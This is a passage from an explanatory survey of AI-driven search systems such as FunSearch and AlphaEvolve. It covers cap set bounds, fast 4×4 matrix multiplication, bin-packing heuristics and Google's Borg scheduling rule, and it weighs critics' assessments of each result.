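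FunSearch found a full-size symmetric I(15, 10) in two of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2194. The researchers then tried sizes at which it could find only part of a full-size set. A set of 43,596 vectors of length 21 gave a bound of 2.2200, and one of 237,984 vectors of length 24, about 69% of full size, gave 2.2202.

About four-fifths of the total improvement, the rise from 2.2184 to 2.2202, came after people had read the code and narrowed the search. They could not have taken this step without FunSearch's first result, since the SAT solver failed to find I(12, 7) even with Tyrrell's hand-made restrictions. Tyrrell had arrived at those restrictions by studying smaller examples and making some educated guesses, so people had contributed to the problem in this way before. This time, the researchers had a short program to study as well as a list of vectors.

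DeepMind's researchers correctly described the result as the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years. It was about three times the size of Tyrrell's improvement, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756, which Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017. Small differences in a growth rate still compound, so 2.2202^1000 is about 2.7 times as large as 2.2180^1000.

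### Davis's criticism

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, reviewed the FunSearch paper three weeks after it appeared and argued that the excitement was unwarranted. Part of the complaint was about publicity, including a Technology Review report that DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics". FunSearch improved two lower bounds, but the problem is still unsolved. The FunSearch paper was more careful and said that the new lower bound was still far from the upper bound.

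The FunSearch paper quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who had once called the cap set problem "perhaps my favourite open question". Davis points out that Tao's main question was whether cap sets can keep filling a fixed share of all 3^*n* points as the dimension grows. Ellenberg and Gijswijt had proved in 2017 that they cannot. Ellenberg also co-authored the FunSearch paper.

Davis's more interesting objection is that the language model's prompt consists of earlier priority functions and does not identify the problem, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it in this role. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly believe that the model "does not use much context about the problem" and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with occasional interesting ideas.

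Davis slightly overstates the point. A one-line description in the cap set skeleton states that the priority function returns the priority for adding a vector "to the cap set". The prompt follows the skeleton's layout, so the model probably saw those words. But FunSearch removes the greedy algorithm and the scoring code from the prompt, and without them the model could not have worked out what makes a priority function good. Davis is right that the results are poor evidence of mathematical understanding in the model.

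He was also surprised that the team had used such a simple skeleton, and suggested several more sophisticated search methods. The team's failed attempt to use information about the current set addresses only one of these suggestions. Omar Fawzi, another co-author, told an audience in 2026 that "choosing a good skeleton is crucial".

Davis was also not satisfied with the paper's explanation that FunSearch succeeds because it favors short programs. A program that tries every possible set and returns the largest is also short, and would find the true optimum given enough time. But FunSearch's programs must also finish within the evaluator's time limit, so being short is not enough. Davis guessed that people could rarely be sure in advance that short programs that finish in time would solve a given problem.

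The symmetry discovery impressed him most. He gave Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it, but added that the discovery depended on FunSearch producing code that a person could read. The number is rhetorical, and the paper attributes the discovery to the team without saying who noticed what. Still, it was people who noticed the pattern, checked it and guessed that it would hold elsewhere.

Davis concluded that FunSearch was among the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. AlphaEvolve's later results make that forecast look wrong. However, AlphaEvolve's prompts can explain the problem to the model, and the lack of such an explanation was the feature of FunSearch that Davis found strangest.

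### The records in late 2026

Davis could not say how much mathematicians would value the 512-point set. Two papers from November 2026 used it. The first, Holden's *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (2026), set new records in nine and eleven dimensions. The table compares the known sizes with those the skeleton produces from a constant priority function. The known sizes up to dimension six are proven maximums.

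| Dimension | Constant priority | Earlier record | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 256 | 496 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,082 | 1,104 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,432 | 2,432 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 5,504 | 5,744 |

FunSearch's record in eight dimensions still stands, and Holden's work helps explain it. He starts with a cap set that stays the same when he swaps the 1s and 2s in two chosen coordinates. If the set has *s* points, and *c* of them have zeros in both coordinates, he can replace those two coordinates with four to get a cap set of 4(*s* + *c*) points, two dimensions higher. The Hill cap has 112 points, 16 of them with zeros in both coordinates, so it gives 4(112 + 16) = 512 points in eight dimensions. Holden checked that this is FunSearch's set in different coordinates.

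The 512-point set is therefore closely related to one that mathematicians had known for decades, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues suspected when they noticed the resemblance. Applying the same step to the classical 236-point set gives Holden's 1,104-point set in nine dimensions, which has three layers of 512, 80 and 512 points. Both outer layers are copies of the FunSearch set. A general AI system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra, helped Holden with exploration, code and the manuscript.

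The lower bound on the capacity has risen further since FunSearch. Lu reports that X-evolve, another system built on language models, reached 2.2203 in 2025 with longer admissible vectors, and that the mathematician Eric Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026. Lu's own bound is 2.2292, which improves on FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's improved on Tyrrell's.

Earlier constructions required every building block to be a cap set. Lu allows lines inside the blocks and uses a separate mechanism to keep lines out of the finished set. The blocks come from FunSearch's 512 points. Deleting one coordinate makes some of these points coincide in pairs, and Lu builds two larger seven-dimensional sets starting from the 160 places where this happens. Lu's paper describes no use of AI beyond FunSearch's points. The upper bound has not improved since 2017.

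## Matrix multiplication: evolving a program that searches for algorithms

FunSearch's cap sets came from short functions that people could read. AlphaEvolve reached its best-known result, a procedure for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, less directly, by evolving a program that then searched for the procedure. DeepMind had already built AlphaTensor solely to find matrix multiplication algorithms, so this problem also offers the closest available comparison between a specialized and a general approach.

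### Why the number of multiplications matters

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Neural networks, computer graphics and scientific simulations spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If A and B are 2 × 2 matrices with product C, then `c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21`, and the other three entries follow the same pattern, for a total of eight multiplications. The same method takes *n*³ multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices.

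In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with only seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out the seven products and the four results:

```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
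p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6        c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                  c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

For example, `p1 + p2` is `a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22`. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct value of `c12`.

Strassen's procedure uses one fewer multiplication than the standard method but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is not worthwhile for a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices. It is useful for large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A computer can cut each large matrix into four blocks and multiply the blocks using the same seven products. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 blocks in the standard way takes a billion multiplications, while adding them takes only a million additions. The computer can cut each block into four again, and so on. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix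 Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains that people struggle to think of the best algorithm for a 100 × 100 matrix, but can build a fast one out of an algorithm for small matrices.

For 4 × 4 matrices, two levels of Strassen's procedure take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling of the matrix size multiplies the count by seven, so the count for *n* × *n* matrices grows like *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about *n*^2.807. This power is called the algorithm's exponent. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest value that the exponents of algorithms can get arbitrarily close to.

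### Algorithms as tensor decompositions

To search for such procedures by computer, researchers represent the task as a three-dimensional array of numbers called the matrix multiplication tensor. The first dimension corresponds to the entries of A, the second to those of B and the third to those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is one of the terms added to give its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

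Three lists of numbers describe each multiplication in Strassen's procedure. For `p1`, the list (1, 0, 0, 0) picks out `a11`, the list (0, 1, 0, −1) gives `b12 − b22`, and the list (0, 1, 0, 1) adds the result to `c12` and `c22`. Multiplying one number from each list, in every possible combination, fills another 64-cell array. An array built this way is called a rank-one tensor.

A decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor into a sum of *r* rank-one tensors gives an algorithm that multiplies any two matrices of the corresponding size using *r* multiplications. The rank of the tensor is the smallest possible *r*.

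For 4 × 4 matrices, the tensor has 4,096 cells, and a decomposition into 48 terms consists of 2,304 numbers. These numbers must reproduce every cell correctly. A computer can check this almost instantly, but finding the numbers is very hard.

Even for small matrices, mathematicians have struggled for decades to find the minimum number of multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices, the minimum is seven. For 3 × 3, Laderman published a procedure with 23 multiplications in 1976, and the best lower bound that holds in every number system is 19. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (October 2026) proved that 23 is optimal in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Whether it is optimal for ordinary numbers is still unknown.

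### The program that AlphaEvolve changed

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program for finding decompositions by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. The program fills the lists with random numbers, adds up the resulting rank-one tensors, and computes the loss, which is the distance between the sum and the matrix multiplication tensor. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times.

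Gradient descent often gets stuck where no small change helps. It also tends to end on values such as 0.4998, which give an approximate decomposition but not an exact one. In the example that Google DeepMind published, AlphaEvolve changed nearly every part of the program over 15 successful mutations:

- **Optimizer and starting values.** The new version starts from smaller random numbers and keeps pulling all numbers gently towards zero.
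- **Noise.** It adds small random changes to the numbers, the gradients and even the target. It also replaces a few numbers at random, which the generated code calls "hallucination". These disturbances can knock the search out of a dead end.
- **Loss.** It penalizes very large numbers, as well as numbers that are far from an integer or half-integer. The second penalty starts at zero and grows, so the search can first find a good approximation and then move towards neat values.
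- **Settings.** It tries different ranges for the old settings and adds ten or so new ones, such as the amount of noise.

Machine learning engineers will recognize most of these techniques. The achievement was finding a combination that works on this problem, and a language model trained on a lot of machine learning code is a natural source of candidates.

The evaluator ran each program on a set of matrix sizes, from several random starting points. The score depended on the fewest multiplications the program reached for each size and on the share of runs that reached that number. Because records are rare, the share helps distinguish programs with the same best result. If two programs both reach 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, the one that does so in more of its runs scores higher.

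Before checking a decomposition, the evaluator rounded each number to the nearest integer or half-integer. The researchers also prompted the language model to aim for nearly whole numbers, which probably encouraged the penalty described above. The product of three half-integers is a multiple of one-eighth, so a computer can add and compare these products without error. If every cell matches after rounding, the algorithm is exactly correct for all matrices, regardless of how the search found it.

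People supplied the evaluator and also shaped the starting program. In the published example, that program already used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, and the original form of the 48-multiplication algorithm turned out to need them. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers improved results by adding their own ideas to the starting program. They report that the 4 × 4 result did not need these additions.

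### The results

AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 sizes. The table shows some of these, plus two sizes where AlphaEvolve only matched the record. The size 3 × 4 × 7 means multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix.

| Size | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 × 6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3 × 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 |
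| 4 × 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

The 14 results are not all independent. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of the best known algorithms, derives the 96-multiplication result for 4 × 4 × 8 by using the 48-multiplication algorithm twice.

Google DeepMind described the 4 × 4 result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. In a footnote, Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, so the claim to be first is less secure than the algorithm itself.

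### Why an older method with 46 multiplications does not count

Procedures with fewer than 49 multiplications have existed since the late 1960s. One that Waksman published in 1970 uses 46 for 4 × 4 matrices. Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, gives a formula with the same count that avoids Waksman's divisions by 2. Both methods rely on the fact that *xy* = *yx* for ordinary numbers. A simple version of the trick, which Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, is:

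```
(a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) = a1·a2 + a1·b1 + b2·a2 + b2·b1
```

The two middle terms are useful because they form `a1·b1 + a2·b2`, which is part of an entry of the product. The term `a1·a2` depends only on a row of A, so the computer can calculate it once and subtract it for every column of B. Likewise, `b2·b1` depends only on a column of B, so the computer can calculate it once and subtract it for every row of A. Each entry of a 4 × 4 product then takes two multiplications instead of four, or 32 for all 16 entries. The subtracted terms take another 16, so even this simple version needs only 48.

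But the formula requires `b2·a2` to equal `a2·b2`, which is true for numbers but usually not for matrices. It therefore fails when the entries are blocks, and the saving cannot build up from one level to the next. Strassen's seven products always keep the entries of A on the left and those of B on the right, as does every algorithm that comes from a tensor decomposition, including AlphaEvolve's.

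Rosowski found that some algorithms outside this class can still work recursively if they have certain properties. But the 46-multiplication methods need commuting entries, so they do not compete with AlphaEvolve's result.

### How much 48 improves on 49

Used recursively, the new algorithm has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.7925, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it uses 12.2 billion multiplications over six levels of recursion. Strassen's algorithm uses 13.8 billion and the standard method 68.7 billion.

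The comparison changes when additions are counted as well as multiplications. Dumas and colleagues estimate that a direct version of the algorithm takes about 10.8*n*^2.7925 operations, while Strassen's procedure, as written above, takes about 7*n*^2.807. On these figures, the new algorithm needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about six trillion rows. Converting the matrices to a different form first reduces the 10.8 to 7, but Strassen's algorithm also benefits from this technique.

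Earlier algorithms already had exponents below 2.7925, and the record that stood for 56 years was specifically for the number of multiplications needed for 4 × 4 matrices. An algorithm that Smirnov published in 2013 multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.774 when combined with its rotated versions. *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication* (2025) identifies a 1982 algorithm by Pan, with an exponent of 2.7734, as the fastest earlier method for matrices of feasible size, and lowers the exponent to 2.7732.

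Theoretical methods reach much lower exponents, but many of them are only worth using on matrices with more than 10^100 rows. Most of this work builds on Strassen's laser method, which extracts many separate matrix products from one carefully chosen tensor. Coppersmith and Winograd used this method to bring the bound on the exponent below 2.376 in 1990, as *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) recounts. AlphaEvolve later played a small part in this work. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reformulated the method's central optimization problem, designed a new algorithm to solve it, and used AlphaEvolve to refine that algorithm. This lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

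This record lasted about two months. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, based on ideas from polynomial multiplication. On 24 November it released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

AlphaEvolve would have struggled to find the second proof the way it found the 48-multiplication algorithm, because its evaluator scores one algorithm at a time and a proof of a lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm.

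OpenAI's theorems also make no progress on the 4 × 4 problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof of the upper bound yields no competitive algorithm for any particular matrix size. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given a constructive proof, but it also concerns approaching the exponent 9/4 with suitably large blocks. According to Maier, the lower bound for *n* × *n* matrices is *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 × 4 matrices, this gives a minimum of only 12.

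### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's original algorithm can multiply matrices of real numbers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers. This is a drawback because one complex multiplication usually takes three or four real ones. The algorithm also doesn't work in number systems that have no square root of −1.

Dumas and colleagues removed this restriction within weeks of AlphaEvolve's launch. They used the fact that (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB for any invertible matrix V. Changing the inputs in this way, and undoing any change to the output, turns one multiplication algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, for instance, has versions that use complex numbers unnecessarily. The researchers asked whether the same was true of AlphaEvolve's algorithm, and found a transformation that left only rational numbers (integers and fractions). They did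 the same for the 3 × 4 × 7 algorithm with 63 multiplications.

The rational version works wherever division by 2 is possible. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has since reduced its rounding errors. The University of Lille's catalogue lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, and nobody has shown that 47 is impossible with ordinary numbers.

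### Flip graphs: a rival without a language model

Shortly after AlphaTensor appeared, Kauers and Moosbauer introduced a much simpler search method that uses no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm, such as the standard one, and makes small random changes that keep it correct. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) describes the two basic moves. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three lists that describe a multiplication, and ⊗ joins them into a rank-one tensor, the moves are:

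```
Flip:       a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b'⊗c'  =  a⊗(b + b')⊗c + a⊗b'⊗(c' − c)
Reduction:  a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b⊗c'   =  a⊗b⊗(c + c')
```

A flip applies to any two terms that share a list. It leaves the number of multiplications unchanged but produces new terms, which may share lists with others. When two terms share two lists, a reduction merges them and saves a multiplication. The flip graph contains all algorithms for a given size and links those that are one move apart. The search is a random walk through this graph. Later versions can also temporarily add a multiplication to escape a dead end.

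The method soon beat AlphaTensor's record for 5 × 5 matrices. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026), restricting the walk to symmetric algorithms later set new records for 5 × 5 and 6 × 6. The 5 × 5 record of 93 that AlphaEvolve matched came from this work.

Progress has continued since AlphaEvolve. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) links the graphs for different sizes, so a search can start from a good algorithm for a neighboring size. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) used this approach for sizes up to 16 × 16 × 16 and improved the best known multiplication counts for 79 of them. The equipment included a 12-core laptop and a 20-core workstation, and the longer runs found one to five improvements a day.

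Flip graph searches usually work modulo 2, because calculations with only 0 and 1 are very fast, and then try to convert the results to ordinary numbers. These searches cannot find the 48-multiplication algorithm, because it requires division by 2, which is division by zero in arithmetic modulo 2. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* works modulo 3 instead, and found algorithms for other tasks that need fractions with 2 in the denominator.

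### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve compared

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, treats the search for a decomposition as a single-player game. The board is the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player subtracts a rank-one tensor of its choice, aiming to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. DeepMind trained a neural network to play this game with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards it receives for its own attempts. The method came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go.

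AlphaTensor's best-known result was an algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but only modulo 2. The record for ordinary numbers remained 49. Researchers later adapted AlphaTensor to design quantum circuits, but it cannot work on arbitrary problems as AlphaEvolve can.

AlphaEvolve, the more general system, had the better published results. For ordinary or complex numbers, it at least matched the best known algorithm for every size up to 5 × 5 × 5, and it needed only 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, where AlphaTensor had not got below 49. The comparison holds some important things constant. Both systems searched for decompositions of the same tensors, and anyone can check their answers exactly. They also came from the same company, and four people worked on both papers.

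The two systems differed in many other ways. AlphaTensor could choose only from a small set of whole numbers, while AlphaEvolve's program could also use complex numbers and halves. AlphaTensor therefore could not have found AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 algorithm. AlphaEvolve also came three years later, with newer hardware and more published research to draw on, and its language models may well have learned from papers on this problem. Google DeepMind compared AlphaEvolve's results with published records and did not rerun AlphaTensor with the same number system and computing budget.

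The records are also a weak way to compare AlphaEvolve with AlphaTensor. By 2025, AlphaTensor held none of the 14 records that AlphaEvolve broke. Seven belonged to Smirnov, four to Kauers and Moosbauer, two to Strassen, and one, set in 1971, to Hopcroft and Kerr. The University of Lille's catalogue still credits AlphaTensor with the best algorithm for 4 × 5 × 5, which uses 76 multiplications.

The results show that a general model in a search loop can produce some of the best known solutions to a problem for which the same company had earlier built a dedicated system. It is unclear how much the general model contributed, because the gradient-based starting program, the choice of number system and the computing budget all changed with it. Flip-graph searches have also set records on this problem with little computing power and no learning, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting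 the model.

The program that found the 48-multiplication algorithm only decomposes tensors, and it runs without a language model. A general language model wrote much of this specialized search for AlphaEvolve, whereas people designed AlphaTensor's by hand.

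## Data-center scheduling: an evolved rule in production

One of the shortest programs AlphaEvolve has produced helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. This is a version of online bin packing, a problem FunSearch has also been used for. Outside researchers have analyzed FunSearch's bin-packing rules in detail, so this section starts with those rules.

### Online bin packing

In online bin packing, each item has to go into a bin of fixed size before the next one arrives, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two old rules do well in practice. First fit puts the item in the first bin with enough room. Best fit puts it in the fullest bin that can still take it.

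Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton that scores every bin when an item arrives and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch changed only the scoring function, starting from best fit. It evolved a separate rule for each of two kinds of test problem. In the OR sets, a standard public collection, item sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 100 and each bin holds 150. In the other kind, item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped in this case and resembles many real scheduling workloads.

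The table gives the number of bins each rule used beyond a lower bound on the best possible packing. An online rule usually cannot reach that bound, because the bound assumes all items are known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
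| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The OR sets increase in size from OR1 to OR4, and FunSearch's lead grows with the number of items in both halves of the table. The largest Weibull problems need roughly 40,000 bins, so best fit opens about 1,500 too many, while the evolved rule opens about a dozen too many.

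### How the evolved rules save bins

The rule for the OR sets is a list of eleven if-then branches that score a bin by how much space the item would leave in it. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that if some bin would have at most 7 units left, the rule picks the tightest fit, more or less as best fit does. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. It never leaves a gap of more than 7 and up to 21 units, because an empty bin is always available and would leave more than that. Five of the eleven branches have no effect.

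Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and the only open bins with room for it have 55 and 90 units free. Best fit picks the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which will stay empty because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule picks the second bin and leaves 50 units, which a later item may fill almost exactly.

The evolved rule leaves more bins partly filled, which saves bins only if enough items arrive later to fill them with little space left over. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average when there are fewer than 90 items. With 500 items, the evolved rule uses about 2% fewer bins.

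The Weibull rule is only a few lines long but much harder to read. It adds three fractions to get a score for each bin, flips the sign unless the item fits perfectly, and then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez compared its choices over 50,000 items with those of worst fit, a rule that always picks the emptiest open bin. In practice, the Weibull rule uses a perfect fit if there is one. If not, it uses the emptiest open bin, as long as this would leave more than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. Otherwise, it opens a new bin.

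Romera-Paredes and colleagues said that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. The cap set functions were. Although the Weibull rule was also written in code, Herrmann and Pallez had to study it by observing its behavior, as they would have studied a neural network.

They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, the largest gap that counts as tight and the smallest gap worth leaving otherwise. With the best settings, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on OR problems and 0.12% fewer on Weibull problems. All their experiments, including the search for good settings, took a few minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that it may have helped to know a rule better than best fit existed. They also took the idea from FunSearch's code, so their result is better evidence of how easy the problem was than of whether FunSearch was useful.

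Herrmann and Pallez also criticize the claim that FunSearch made progress on an established open problem. They found no earlier work on packing items from these distributions when the rule's designer knows the distribution in advance. FunSearch was therefore compared with rules meant for any mixture of items, while it had practice problems drawn from the same source as the test. On cap sets, by contrast, it had to beat a record that specialists had set on the same problem.

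### How far the rules generalize

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five rules evolved with language models against five hand-made ones. The 6,064 test problems came from 12 datasets and varied widely in item sizes and bin capacity. They left out the OR1 and OR2 datasets because these were too close to the training data.

Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's OR rule came second, though the OR rule was not the outright winner on any dataset. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12 datasets, including one with a different Weibull distribution. On average, it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules barely changed their overall results.

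Sim and colleagues suggest weighing the gains from such specialized rules against the considerable resources needed to find them. The resources needed have since fallen. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same kind, reports a rule, found after about 200 calls to a language model, that reduces the excess on Weibull problems from FunSearch's 0.68% to 0.55%.

How much the poor generalization matters depends on who uses the rule. It would be a serious fault in a rule for a software library, where the next user's items could be any size. But a company that schedules jobs in its own data centers has records of its workload and can test a rule on the kind of work it will handle.

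### Google's Borg scheduler

Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs certain amounts of processing power (CPU) and memory, and each machine has certain amounts free. The machines are the bins and the jobs are the items, but each item has two sizes instead of one.

The second size creates a new kind of waste. If a machine runs out of CPU but still has plenty of free memory, it cannot take another job, so the memory sits idle. Engineers call this unused capacity stranded resources.

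Google DeepMind used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the function that ranks machines for each incoming job. The search started from the function that Borg was already using and arrived at this formula:

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

c = CPU the job needs / CPU free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
```

Borg favors the machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero. A job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory gives these scores on three machines:

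| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 | −5.8 |
| 20 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.2 |

The last two terms of the formula measure balance: their sum is 2 when the job takes the same share of the free CPU as of the free memory, and it grows as the shares move apart. The second machine scores badly for this reason. Two jobs of this size would use up its four CPUs and strand 32 GB of memory. On the other two machines, jobs of this shape could use up both resources.

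The first two terms favor machines with more room. Between two equally balanced machines, the job goes to the emptier one, so the third machine beats the first. A rule like best fit would choose the first machine, which the job would fill the most. FunSearch's rules reward a very tight fit, but under this formula a job that exactly fills a machine scores −4, the lowest score possible for a balanced placement.

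The rule gives balance more weight than room. The terms for room add up to at most 2, because a job that fits takes at most all of each resource. If the job's share of one resource on a machine is more than about 3.7 times its share of the other, the penalty for imbalance exceeds 2, and the machine ranks below every perfectly balanced one, no matter how full the balanced one is.

### Testing and deployment

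AlphaEvolve's evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that ran each candidate rule on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Google then tried the winning rule on more recent data that the search had not used. The rule did better than the one in production, so Google rolled it out to all its data centers.

According to Google DeepMind, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year when AlphaEvolve launched in May 2025.

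In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% would be equivalent to 7,000 machines. Outsiders cannot check Google's figure because the company has published the new formula but not the old one, the simulator or the workload data. Google gives only an average, so the new rule could do worse in some data centers. The figure is more credible because Google measured it in operation as well as in simulation and had financial reasons to get it right.

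The rule cannot put a job on an unsuitable machine, such as one with too little memory, because Borg first narrows the list to available machines that can run the job. The formula only affects the order of those machines, and Borg also considers other objectives when it makes the final choice. A bad formula would still waste resources. The filtering is done by the software around the rule, so it would work equally well with a human-written formula.

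Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose the placements. The white paper reports that the evolved code performed better, but gives no numbers for the comparison. It also lists practical advantages. Engineers can read the formula, predict what it will do, and trace a strange placement back to the numbers that caused it. Deploying it means replacing one small function, whereas neural networks often need special hardware. The four-term formula does have these advantages, but FunSearch's Weibull rule, which is also short, would have offered far fewer of them.

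### The rule and the system that found it

The program that Google deployed uses arithmetic to calculate a score from four numbers, and the same numbers always give the same score. It contains no language model, so it does not change when Google updates Gemini, and Borg would go on using it if Google switched AlphaEvolve off.

AlphaEvolve is a much larger system than the scheduling formula it produced. It needs Gemini, a database of programs and an evaluator, and it can work on any task that its user can score. Google DeepMind has also used it on rules for Google's Spanner database. The formula and AlphaEvolve need different kinds of testing. To decide whether to deploy the formula, Google had to know how it would place jobs, and could find out without understanding how Gemini had produced it. Finding out what else AlphaEvolve might produce requires examining the language model, the evaluator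 and the user's instructions.

Customers who buy AlphaEvolve as a cloud service get the system that finds rules. The rules they then run day to day may be as simple as the Borg formula, or hundreds of lines long and hard to follow.

The drawback of this separation is that a fixed formula cannot adapt. Google DeepMind describes this one as tailored to the company's workloads and capacity, and the bin-packing tests show how badly a tailored rule can do on unfamiliar data. If Google's jobs changed enough, someone would have to find a new rule, by another search or by hand.

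### Scheduling experiments outside Google

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the same approach on 11 research problems in computer systems (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025). They mainly used OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and scored most candidates in simulators. The table lists the problems that involve scheduling or placement.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
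|---|---|---|
| Run jobs on cheap, interruptible machines in one region | Best published policy | 7% more savings on average, up to 16.7% |
| The same in several regions | The team's own extension of that policy | 26% lower cost |
| Place AI models on graphics processors | Published method | 18.5% lower cost |
| Balance parts of an AI model across processors | Unpublished program from an AI company | Same balance, computed in 3.7 ms instead of 19.6 ms |
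| Order database transactions as they arrive | Best published method | No improvement |
| Order a batch of transactions known in advance | The same method | 34% shorter total running time |

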